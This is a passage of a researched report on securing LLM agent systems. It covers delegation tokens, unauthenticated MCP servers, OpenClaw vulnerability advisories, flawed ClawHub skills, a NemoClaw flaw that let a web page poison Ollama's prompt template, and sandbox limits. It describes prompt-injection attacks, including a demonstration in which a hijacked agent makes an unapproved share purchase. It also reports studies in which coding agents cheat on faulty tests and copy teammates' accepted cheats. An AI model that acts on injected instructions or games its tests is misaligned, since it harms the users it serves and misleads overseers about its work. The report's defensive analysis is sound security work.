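Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards against their own eight requirements and found that none meets all eight. The comparison rests on their reading of the specifications, and they invite others to challenge it. Combining standards would also require common terms, and *Authorization Architectures* points out that there is no widely used vocabulary for describing a task's purpose or a delegation's limits. The shop and the payment service would have to agree in advance on what "order 1182, damaged" means before the service could enforce it.

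### How well the broker works

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these ideas in a broker of about 160 lines of Python. It blocked the four attacks that had succeeded against their default runtime. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a restriction from a token, and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.

A simulation of 2,000 delegations measured how far an attack could spread in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, each combining a tool with a resource. A hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with a shared bearer credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. Each broker decision took about 2.6 microseconds, far less than a call to a model.

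The broker limits a hijacked sub-agent to its task, however large the organisation is. This follows from the design, and the simulation mainly confirms that the code implements it correctly. The ratio between 8,100 and 1.5 is less informative, because a larger simulated environment would raise 8,100 and leave 1.5 unchanged. Dantuluri and Sundi do not report the reduction as a percentage for this reason.

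The test also left out much of what makes delegation difficult. The agents were scripts, with no live model involved, and each task came with its correct permissions already specified. Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they examined. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and have not released the broker's code for others to check.

The broker can stop a confused deputy attack only if the attacker wants something the agent's token doesn't permit, so Dantuluri and Sundi's claim that it blocks the attack needs qualifying too. A stolen token also works for an attacker who can impersonate the program it belongs to, which they state as an assumption of the design.

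Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with two small live models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 attacks and Llama-3.2-3B in 44 of 45, and DelegateGuard blocked every one of these actions. In longer tests, where the agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked tasks without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it. The agents still completed all 45 legitimate tasks. Stronger models would probably propose fewer harmful actions, but DelegateGuard's decisions do not depend on the model.

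Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) show in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* that a correctly signed token is not enough to make an action safe. They built a four-agent system in LangGraph in which a validator reviews each proposed action and an executor carries it out. They then replaced the validator with a program that held the signing key and forged every approval.

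Checking the signature made no difference because the forged approvals were validly signed. Separately checking each action against a written policy stopped every unsafe action, even though the validator remained compromised. Safin and colleagues conclude that a signature establishes where an approval came from but does not make the action permissible. Their policy agreed with their own safety labels on all 60 tasks, so the experiment does not show how hard it is to write a correct policy for a real business.

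### MCP servers in practice

Narrow tokens help only if the service at the end of the chain checks them, and many services do not. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers among 28,715 candidates identified through two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of the live servers, 40.55% offered their tools without requiring a credential, 29.00% used fixed keys and 30.45% used OAuth.

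The 40.55% figure overstates the risk to real data. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the open servers they randomly sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a customer database that a company had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the 2,428 MCP servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. This result should not be extended to all MCP servers that use OAuth, because the 119 were not a random sample. The researchers could test only servers where new client programs can register automatically, and 96.6% of the 119 had flaws in that registration. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and those servers may well be safer.

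Of the 119 servers, 81 passed requests to another service using a credential for the user's account there, which adds another hop after the agent's own delegation. In some cases, the server's connection to that service lacked a protection that the agent's connection to the server had. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rapid changes to the MCP specification may partly explain the uneven security. The first version, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and later versions added and revised the rules several times.

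### Misleading another agent within its permissions

One agent can still mislead another into misusing permissions that the second agent properly holds. Okta describes a demonstration by the security team Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The research agent hid instructions in its reply, and the financial assistant then bought ten shares without approval. The user saw only a summary of the news.

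Okta, which sells identity services, presents narrower tokens as part of the solution and gives the example of a research agent whose token does not allow trading. A narrower token for the research agent would not have prevented the trade, because the financial assistant made it and was allowed to trade. Okta also proposes that the user approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the agents cannot reach, which would have helped more.

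Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit on permission checks. A check that considers who is acting, for what purpose, with which type of data and towards which destination, but not the content itself, cannot distinguish a harmless message from a secret one that matches the same description. If it allows the harmless message to go where an attacker can read it, it must also allow the secret one.

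All nine leaks that remained in their longer tests were of this kind, and all occurred in a code-review task where the agent had to post comments that outsiders could read. In a related test, a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. The refund assistant has the same weakness wherever it writes to customers, because a check that ignores content cannot distinguish a reply about a delivery date from one that includes another customer's address.

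### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also lead each other to misbehave without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

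Each agent could read and write files in its own copy of the task, run the tests and submit its work. An agent could cheat using only these permissions, so a token check would not have prevented it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Some agents still cheated when the teammate's cheat was marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record also cheated.

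Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that agents may treat acceptance as permission. In support of this, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they saw an empty record without that sentence. The second is that the record shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

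Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. However, none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks worked on a second problem, so how far cheating spreads evidently depends on the task.

An agent's response also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so this result may not hold in other settings.

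Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show that a refund agent would copy an improper refund. But the refund agents might well share a log of earlier decisions, and an improper refund marked "approved" would resemble the accepted cheats in Vaid's records.

Some findings suggest how to design such a log. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%, so starting a new agent for each customer should limit the carry-over. The timing of a warning also matters. After an honest teammate's warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared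 with 20% if it had not labelled the cheat.

This is a reason for the shop to check a refund against the warehouse's records before the log marks it as approved. Removing refused refunds from the log might also help, but Vaid did not test whether removing rejected work stops the spread.

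## Which vulnerabilities do agent systems inherit from the software beneath them?

Agent systems inherit vulnerabilities from four places, and in the refund assistant they might look like this:

| Source | Example in the refund assistant | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime's own code | The permission gate checks a refund only after sending it | The runtime's developers |
| Packages the runtime depends on | An outdated library for reading PDF invoices | The library's maintainers, then everyone who ships a copy |
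| Skills | A parcel-tracking skill that puts text from an email into a system command | The skill's author |
| Connected services | A model server that accepts requests from anyone | Whoever configures the service |

Automatic tools can count such flaws easily. It is much harder to tell which of them an attacker could use.

### Why an ordinary bug matters more here

Most of these flaws are familiar from other software. Path traversal, for example, lets someone who supplies a file name reach files outside the intended folder. This mistake might expose other people's pictures in a photo-resizing service that can read only uploaded photos, but in an installed agent it could expose the user's documents, keys and saved passwords.

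An agent can also make a nearly harmless bug dangerous by reading text that other programs ignore. Underhill's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (2026) reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13 copied parts of incoming connection requests into their logs without sanitizing them. A stranger's text in a log file is usually just a nuisance, but it becomes a prompt injection if an agent reads the log to diagnose a fault. OpenClaw's maintainers noted that the impact is limited for anyone who does not feed logs to a model or other automation.

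Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the runtime inserted the name of the working folder into the model's standing instructions without checking it, so whoever named the folder could write instructions for the agent. Other flaws do not depend on the model's judgement. If the runtime copies a password into an error message, the password leaks even if the model refuses every dangerous request.

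### What 602 OpenClaw advisories contain

An advisory is a published notice of a software vulnerability, usually with its severity and its fix. OpenClaw published 602 advisories on GitHub between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Zhang and colleagues collected them all to test ClawAudit, their set of rules for finding flaws in agent runtimes. They could use 446. They excluded 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because these involved no JavaScript or TypeScript code that their tools could scan. An appendix to the paper counts only 365 advisories with a link to a fix, which does not quite match these figures.

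The total number of advisories depends on how many people looked for flaws and how many flaws the maintainers disclosed, so it does not show that OpenClaw is less secure than other runtimes.

Of the 446, OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers rated 12 critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The advisories cover 84 types of weakness, of which these were the most common:

| Weakness | Advisories | What goes wrong |
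|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | 77 | A caller gets around a permission check |
| Path traversal | 31 | A supplied file name leads outside the permitted folder |
| Command injection | 30 | Supplied text becomes part of a command that the machine runs |
| Improper access control | 21 | The runtime does not properly restrict who can use a resource |
| Server-side request forgery | 20 | The runtime contacts an address the attacker chose, which may be on a private network |
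| Missing authorization | 18 | The runtime performs an action without any permission check |

Failed permission checks are the most common of the listed flaws. Every defence that moves responsibility for security from the model to the runtime therefore relies on code that contains many of the known flaws.

Zhang and colleagues sort the flaws into five categories, according to where the missing check belonged:

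- **Prompt handling:** outside text enters the prompt or the agent's memory as if it were trusted.
- **Tool and skill execution:** text from a user or the model changes which command runs, which file opens or which skill loads.
- **Permission and isolation:** a tool or skill can reach more of the machine than it should.
- **Network and communication:** the runtime contacts an unsafe address, or puts secrets into logs and messages.
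- **Authentication and authorization:** the runtime does not check who is asking, or whether that person may use the resource.

The categories come from applying STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats, to the path untrusted data takes through OpenClaw's design. They leave out most flaws that appear only while a program is running, such as overload under heavy traffic.

### How well ClawAudit finds them

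The widely used tools Semgrep and CodeQL search source code for risky patterns. Their standard rules target ordinary web applications, so Zhang and colleagues wrote 47 more rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. One new rule flags code that builds a file path from supplied text without checking that the path stays inside the permitted folder.

The rules were written using 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 and tested on the 217 published afterwards. On the later advisories, the rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. Rates on the earlier advisories were similar, so the rules were not just fitted to the examples used to write them.

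ClawAudit was best at detecting flaws that follow a recognisable pattern in the code. Its rules detected 13 of the 15 advisories about symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, while standard Semgrep detected none. The rules did worse on incomplete blocklists, detecting 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. A tool cannot detect that a blocklist is missing a dangerous address unless its rules specify what the list should contain.

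Zhang and colleagues' scoring method overstates how well the tools detect flaws. For each advisory, they scanned the pre-fix versions of the files that the fix changed, and counted a detection if the tool flagged anything in them. A high score therefore shows that the rules can direct an auditor to a relevant file, but not that they found the flaw. A tool that flagged every file would score 100%. The method can also miss a correct detection when the fault is in a file that the fix did not change. Zhang and colleagues chose it because fixes often rearrange code, which makes matching by line unreliable.

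The researchers also tested the tools on live code, scanning the 16,433 files in OpenClaw as it stood on 5 June 2026. Semgrep reported 3,473 findings and CodeQL reported 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each tool and judged only 6 of the 50 correct. A finding counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

All six correct findings came from narrow rules and none from the rules that fired most often, so the share of correct findings across the whole scan may be lower than 12%. CodeQL's standard rules produced 216 findings on the same code, although 21 of the 104 queries did not finish within four hours. Some of ClawAudit's advantage probably comes from flagging far more code. ClawAudit could help an auditor decide where to start reading, but a developer who received thousands of mostly false alarms would soon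 ignore them.

### Flaws in other frameworks and packages

The pattern is much the same outside OpenClaw. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. The advisories affected 133 packages, 84 of which were mainly for running or coordinating language models.

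Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each. Deserialization turns stored data back into program objects, and if done unsafely, it can run code hidden in the data. Shifat and colleagues cite a deserialization flaw in vLLM, a program for running models, and a template flaw in spacy-llm that let an attacker run arbitrary code.

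Researchers found no new type of weakness specific to language models, partly because advisories take their weakness types from an existing catalogue. A new kind of flaw would probably receive the nearest existing label.

To see what the labels left out, Shifat and colleagues annotated 100 of the advisories using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Supply-chain risk applied to 44, excessive agency (a model having more autonomy or permission than it should) to 20, and prompt injection to 18. Seven advisories involved prompt injection, excessive agency and unchecked use of the model's output together. The official label for such a case might be "command injection", which correctly describes the faulty code but omits that an attacker could reach it by writing to the agent. GitHub's records have no field for this, so the shop's programmer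 would have to read each advisory to find out.

Vendors' notices for agent products describe similar flaws:

- **NeMo Agent Toolkit:** NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) covers the user-interface component of this toolkit for building agents. The fix is in version 1.3.0.
- **NemoClaw:** This is NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw and other agents in a sandbox. Cybersecurity Help's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports a medium-severity flaw that could disclose information. A notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists 0.0.13 and 0.0.18 as fixed versions, so operators need at least 0.0.18 to cover everything in it.
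- **OpenShell:** This is the sandbox that NemoClaw uses. NVIDIA's August 2026 update fixed 18 flaws across the two products, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and one of those allowed a program to escape the sandbox.

Agent systems can also inherit flaws from the packages that their language models' code depends on. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models, which together used 388 outside packages. Of the models whose repositories listed the package versions they needed, 75.8% listed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Half of the vulnerabilities went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally.

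This is only indirect evidence about agents, because Liu and colleagues studied repositories for models, not agent runtimes. A project can also list a vulnerable package without ever calling the vulnerable code.

### Flaws in skills

The largest study of skills, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), examined all 48,682 skills listed in March 2026 on ClawHub, the largest public marketplace for them. It looked for honest mistakes by skill developers, not deliberate attacks.

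Of the 3,128 skills whose package versions could be determined, 1,555 (49.6%) depended on a version with a known vulnerability. Those 1,555 skills make up 3.2% of the whole marketplace, because most skills declare no packages and more than half contain no code.

Li and colleagues then checked whether text supplied by an agent could reach the vulnerable function in each package, and found that it could in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). Many skills never loaded the affected package, or used it only for development and testing. Others loaded it but never called the faulty function. A large share of the advisories were for denial-of-service flaws, which usually matter to programs that serve network requests, and skills rarely do that.

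Mistakes in skill authors' own code were rarer but much easier to exploit. Automatic tools flagged 848 skills in which text from the agent seemed to reach a system command or a function that runs code. Two researchers reviewed these by hand, and the final count was 315 exploitable skills. In a sandbox, Li and colleagues exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skill authors' code and none of 14 vulnerable packages. They chose these cases partly to cover different kinds of flaw, so the contrast is more informative than the exact rates.

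One of the exploitable skills, which booked business travel, inserted city names and dates into a system command without checking them. A destination in a malicious approval email could therefore become part of the command. The parcel-tracking skill in the refund assistant would have the same flaw if it inserted unchecked tracking numbers into a system command.

Li and colleagues also gave 200 of the flagged skills to a live agent running GPT-4o mini and planted harmless test commands in the content it read. The commands ran for 97 of the skills (48.5%). But in 95 of those cases, the agent had put the planted text into its own command line, and the shell ran it before the skill started. Of the 97 skills, 56 had no exploitable flaw of their own.

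The researchers then repeated the 97 successful cases with a different tool for starting programs. It passed each piece of text directly to the skill as data, without a command shell to interpret it. The planted commands ran in 10 cases, compared with 92 in a repeat test with the original tool. Changing only the runtime therefore prevented most of the attacks, and anyone who scanned only the skills would have attributed the vulnerability to the wrong software.

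The 48.5% rate cannot be generalised to all skills, because every skill in the sample had already been flagged. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model. In a few trials, the larger GPT-4o refused recognisable code but passed on values that looked like ordinary dates or web addresses. Newer models probably refuse more, but a skill that expects a web address always needs the agent to pass one on.

Skills also carry risks in their written instructions. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills contained risky installation commands in the instruction file that the agent reads, compared with about 40 in separate installation scripts. Commands in the instruction file do not run automatically, but an agent may run them. Passwords were rarely printed where the agent could read them, with 22 confirmed cases and perhaps 125 more.

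### NemoClaw and the model server beneath it

Software that is safe in its usual setting can become unsafe when another product changes that setting. NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*. The agent runs inside the OpenShell sandbox. Its model can run on the user's own machine through Ollama, a popular model server that stays outside the sandbox.

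Ollama does not require a password. It normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, which keeps other computers out but not the user's own web browser. An attacker can use DNS rebinding to make the browser treat a local program as part of the attacker's website. Ollama's developers dealt with this in 2024 by adding a check on the host name in each request.

The check does not run when Ollama is set to accept connections from other machines. NemoClaw used that setting so that the agent in its sandbox could reach the model. Each decision had a reason, but together they exposed a server without a password to any web page the user opened. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that the security firm Oasis Security found this weakness. Forkast attributes it to a deployment decision, not a flaw in the model.

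An attacker could use the weakness to change the template Ollama uses to turn a conversation into text for the model. Hidden instructions would then appear in every later conversation, even if the agent supplied its own standing instructions. The sandbox would still restrict the agent's access to the machine, but the attacker could influence everything the agent was allowed to do. If the refund assistant ran this way, a member of staff could expose it to attack by opening a malicious web page, even if no customer had sent an email.

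Oasis tested the whole attack on a Mac with Firefox. The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks as of 25 August 2026. However, Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports that the security firm Rapid7 found 7,675 Ollama servers exposed on the open internet on 10 November 2026, and that 54.8% had model names that Rapid7 read as signs of unauthorised activity. Those servers are not necessarily NemoClaw installations, and a server behind a home router would not appear in such a scan.

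### How a fix reached NemoClaw's users

Ollama added its host-name check in version 0.1.29, released on 14 March 2024, and the security firm NCC Group published an advisory the following month. Two years later, NemoClaw could include an up-to-date copy of Ollama and still run without this protection, because NemoClaw's own setting turned the check off.

On 31 March 2026, a NemoClaw contributor proposed limiting Ollama to local connections. The proposal, fdzdev's *fix(security): bind Ollama to localhost instead of 0.0.0.0* (2026), named DNS rebinding as one of the dangers and was still open in April. NVIDIA published its notice of the vulnerability, CVE-2026-65105, on 25 August, almost five months after the proposal.

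Sources differ on which NemoClaw version contains the fix. NVIDIA's notice covers NemoClaw for Linux up to version 0.0.25, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). It also links the fix to that version, which therefore appears as both affected and repaired. eSecurity Planet advises administrators to check that their copy contains the specific code change. The Hacker News, citing Oasis's head of research Elad Luz, gives 0.0.35 as the fixed version for macOS and Linux.

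Both may be right about different parts of the fix. NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*, in its edition for version 0.0.31, already describes Ollama as accepting only local connections, with a password-protected relay for all others. The edition for 0.0.35 adds that NemoClaw resets the Ollama services it manages to accept only local connections. An operator on Linux or macOS would be safest with 0.0.35 or later.

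On Windows, NemoClaw can use a copy of Ollama installed directly on the system. Its setup opens that copy to all network connections so that programs in Docker containers or the Linux environment on Windows can reach it. This setup does not use the password-protected relay, according to NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server*. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.34 introduced a Windows installation that came with a warning instead of a fix.

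Later changes kept this route working. The *NemoClaw v0.0.39 release* notes mention restarting Ollama on Windows with a "reachable binding", a network setting that lets the agent connect. NVIDIA's August release notes still include support for Ollama on Windows. Windows had no fix as of 25 August 2026, and it is unclear whether a later release provided one. NVIDIA's notice lists only Linux as affected, so a Windows user who read it could reasonably conclude that they didn't need to do anything.

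The notice lists only information disclosure and denial of service as possible results, but Oasis showed that an attacker could change what the agent's model reads. An administrator who relied on the notice might install the update and never check the model. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), which summarizes a report by the security news site Dark Reading, points out that closing the network hole does not remove instructions already hidden in the template. eSecurity Planet recommends keeping a known-good copy of the template to compare against.

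### Where other fixes stall

Fixes for ordinary packages also have to pass through several groups. If the refund assistant's PDF library had a flaw, the library's maintainers would have to release a corrected version. The runtime's developers would then have to adopt it, followed by any company that packages the runtime, and the shop would have to install the update.

Sometimes there is no fix to pass on. About one in five advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected had no fix at the time, including 10 of the 22 for Go packages. A fix can also be hard to identify from the advisory. Zhang and colleagues found 73 OpenClaw advisories that were too recent for the vulnerability database they used, and another 52 whose database entries had no link to the code change. A company that packages OpenClaw would have to search for those changes by hand to apply them without adopting a whole new version.

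Notices can also lose detail when other organisations repeat them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), published one day after NVIDIA's August notice, lists the affected software only as "multiple versions" of NemoClaw and OpenShell. Administrators still have to read NVIDIA's notice to learn whether their version is affected.

More often, a fix exists but downstream developers don't adopt it. Li and colleagues found that 78.3% of the skills with vulnerable packages were "born vulnerable", meaning at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. In these cases, the flaw had typically been public for 676 days. A corrected version was available for 98.6% of the package entries with already-public flaws.

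The 78.3% figure includes versions that the scanning tool chose because the author had not specified one. When Li and colleagues counted only versions that authors had specified, the share was 57.1%. By contrast, an earlier study of npm, the main package collection for JavaScript, found that 93% of vulnerabilities entered projects before anyone had disclosed them. Automatic update tools suit that situation because a new fix can trigger an update, but a skill that starts with an old version has already missed that trigger.

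Copying explains many of the vulnerable package versions in skills. Five authors published their skills with complete lists of the Python packages installed on their own computers. These lists accounted for 85.8% of the vulnerable Python package versions that authors had specified exactly. One author put the same 127-line list into 40 skills. Near-identical skills are common across the marketplace, and fixing one copy does not fix the others.

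Six months later, Li and colleagues checked the skills that were still listed. Of the vulnerabilities whose status they could determine, 88.7% were still there, and skill authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7% of cases. Yet 55% of the vulnerable skills had received a new version in the meantime, so many authors were still working on their skills but did not update the packages.

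Liu and colleagues found a similar split in the model repositories they studied. Only 17.3% had accepted a code change that addressed a vulnerability, but when maintainers did update a vulnerable package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the corrected version's release. The 17.3% figure may be somewhat low, because the search relied on words such as "security" and would have missed updates that did not use them.

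Agent input could reach a vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the skills with vulnerable packages, so updating everything at once may not be the best use of a small team's time. Li and colleagues recommend that marketplaces prioritize flaws in skill authors' own code over package alerts, and rank those alerts by whether an agent can reach the flaw. This is sensible for skills, but their 3.0% estimate assumes an attacker who controls only the content the agent reads.

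The NemoClaw attacker used a different route, from a web page through the browser to the model server. A ranking based only on the agent's input would have missed that route. A scanner that compared version numbers would also have missed it, because Ollama had contained the relevant fix since March 2024. The shop would have had to check which network connections Ollama accepted, and check again after any NemoClaw update that could have changed the setting.

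## What does a sandbox contain, and what does it leave open?

A sandbox restricts a program no matter what the program tries to do, so it can still protect the machine after an attacker hijacks the model or exploits an inherited flaw. Suppose a customer sends the refund assistant a PDF invoice that exploits the assistant's outdated PDF library and takes over the program reading the file. What the attacker can reach then depends on how that program is sandboxed.

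### From separate processes to virtual machines

The weakest arrangement is to run the PDF reader as a separate process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a crash in the reader does not bring down the runtime. But the reader still runs as the same user as the runtime, so an attacker who controls the reader can open any file that user can open.

A container gives the reader its own view of the machine's files, running programs and network. It sees only the folders connected to the container, such as a folder of incoming invoices. However, the containers on a machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files and makes connections for programs. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to escape the container and take over the machine.

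Kernel limits reduce this risk by refusing requests that the program has no reason to make. A PDF reader, for example, has to open files but never needs to restart the machine. On Linux, Landlock restricts which files a program can open, and seccomp restricts its system calls, which are its requests to the kernel. Operators can apply these limits with or without a container. gVisor handles most system calls itself, so few of the program's requests reach the real kernel. Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, includes instructions for running OpenClaw in gVisor.

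A small virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. This makes it the strongest of the common sandboxes, though it usually takes longer to start than a container.

These layers may not stop the PDF reader from sending the invoices to a stranger. To prevent that, the operator adds a list of network addresses each agent may contact. The PDF reader needs none, while the refund agent needs the payment service. Data could still leak through any address on the list, because the service there may pass on whatever the agent sends.

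The operator also has to decide what to put inside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes running the tools inside and keeping the Gateway outside. The Gateway is the process that holds OpenClaw's credentials, settings and connections to messaging services. A hijacked tool then cannot simply read the credentials from the Gateway's files, but the sandbox does not contain an attack that exploits a flaw in the Gateway. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the agent itself inside a sandbox.

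### How OpenShell enforces a policy

NemoClaw's sandbox, OpenShell, combines kernel limits with a list of network addresses. An operator writes the sandbox's policy before the run, in a text file that an auditor can read without knowing how to program. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), NemoClaw applies a baseline policy for file access and outgoing network connections when it creates the sandbox.

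For the refund assistant, the policy might let the agents read the folder of incoming invoices, write to one working folder, and connect to the mail server, the order database, the payment service and the language model. OpenShell blocks anything the policy does not expressly permit. If the malicious PDF made the reader look for saved passwords elsewhere on the machine, the attempt would fail without a specific rule against it.

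The security company Trend Micro explains that OpenShell uses Landlock and checks file reads, tool calls and network requests before they take effect. The check runs outside the agent's process, so a hijacked model's output cannot override it. The coding agent that could edit its own list of approved commands lacked this separation.

A policy written in advance will sometimes omit an address that the agent legitimately needs. OpenShell intercepts requests to unlisted addresses and lets the operator approve them. This makes an incomplete policy usable, but safety then depends on how carefully the operator reviews each request. Anthropic cites approval fatigue as a reason for setting boundaries in advance in its coding agent, Claude Code. The operating system restricts which files and network addresses Claude Code's commands can reach.

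In April 2026, NemoClaw's default list included the model services of NVIDIA and Anthropic, GitHub, the npm package registry, Telegram and several of OpenClaw's own sites. These are convenient for a personal assistant, but some of them carry messages or files for anyone with an account. A rule that checks only for Telegram's address allows messages to a stranger's account as well as the owner's, so it would not stop the "deep-work" skill that sent reports to an outside Telegram account. The shop should remove Telegram and GitHub from its list, since refunds require neither.

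### What OpenClaw 2.0 leaves switched off

Many OpenClaw users run without a sandbox because they have to turn it on themselves. The project released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026 (Rudolph, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*), but the old defaults remain. TechSpot reports that sandboxing is still off by default, and OpenClaw's September documentation shows that commands still run without prompting the user. Administrators can run one command to see how their installation executes tools and another to audit its security settings.

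The release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, describe several new protections that are optional or incomplete:

- When OpenClaw sends work to another machine, it runs the work directly unless the operator asks for a container for each session.
- Each session can now have its own permission level, from read-only to full access, but sessions that existed before the update keep the old settings until someone chooses a level.
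- Guests whose sessions require a sandbox each get a separate one, but this separation does not extend to the child sessions they start.
- A new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk and relies on file permissions to protect them.

The last of these matters more when sandboxing is off. A command that runs on the Gateway's machine under the Gateway's user account could probably read the store, because file permissions mainly protect one user's files from other users.

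Version 2.0 can also insert a protected credential into an approved web request without showing it to the model. This would suit the shop's payment key, but the feature does not cover commands that run in containers. If the shop turned on container sandboxing, it would need another way to keep the key from its tools.

When turned on, OpenClaw's sandbox has fairly strict default settings. Documentation from May, before version 2.0, lists the defaults as Docker containers with no network access and a separate working folder. Without network access, the agent can't install packages, which gives operators a reason to loosen that setting. Tools that the operator marks as "elevated" run outside the sandbox.

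Two other settings could give the shop less protection than it expects. One mode sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the main conversation on the host, so it would not protect the machine from customers' mail if the assistant read that mail in its main conversation. OpenClaw also creates one container per agent by default, not one per session, so a file left behind while the agent handled one customer's email could still be there when it handled the next.

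### Harmful messages and files that a sandbox lets through

A sandbox checks where traffic goes, but the harm may come from what a message requests. If the kettle email hijacks the main agent, that agent can send the refund agent a request to refund the wrong order. This message and the refund agent's request to the payment service both go to permitted addresses in the usual format, so a sandbox that allows proper refunds would allow this one too.

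According to Trend Micro, if NemoClaw's policy lets an agent contact a billing service through MCP, OpenShell allows the connection without examining what the agent asks the service to do. It also doesn't check whether the agent's instructions came from a tool description that an attacker had altered. Trend Micro calls this a limit of scope, not a design flaw, and compares OpenShell to a network firewall that cannot stop an attack hidden in a valid database request. It criticizes NemoClaw for having nothing else that makes these checks.

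Trend Micro sells security products, so it benefits when customers believe they need another layer of security. Its main recommendation is software that inspects each tool action before it runs, and it describes the market for such software as growing. It also cites a BlueRock Security scan of more than 9,000 MCP servers, which found command injection flaws in 43%. That figure shows the services that agents connect to are often unsafe, but it does not measure how often harmful instructions get through OpenShell.

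Trend Micro's technical point still holds, and it is consistent with NVIDIA's description of the product. NVIDIA describes guardrails for network connections and files, with an operator who approves additional addresses. It does not claim that they check the meaning of messages. The criticism therefore matters most to buyers who assumed "guardrails" covered everything an agent might do wrong.

An attacker who gets a false statement into an agent's stored notes today may influence a decision a month later. Trend Micro says NemoClaw offers no defence against this. A sandbox can restrict which programs write to the notes, but it cannot verify that a note from a permitted program is true.

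Files can also carry an attack out of the sandbox. When OpenClaw uses OpenShell to run its tools, the default "mirror" mode copies the working folder into the sandbox before each command and back to the user's machine afterwards, according to OpenClaw's documentation. A hijacked agent could write a script or settings file that does little damage inside the sandbox, which would then be copied to the user's machine. If another program there trusted the file and ran it, any commands in it would run with that program's permissions.

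The alternative "remote" mode does not copy changes back automatically. This makes it better suited to an agent that reads mail from strangers, though staff may still fetch files from the sandbox by hand. The shop could decide in advance which kinds of file may leave the sandbox, for example allowing a plain list of order numbers but not scripts or spreadsheets with macros.

### Sandbox failures disclosed in 2026

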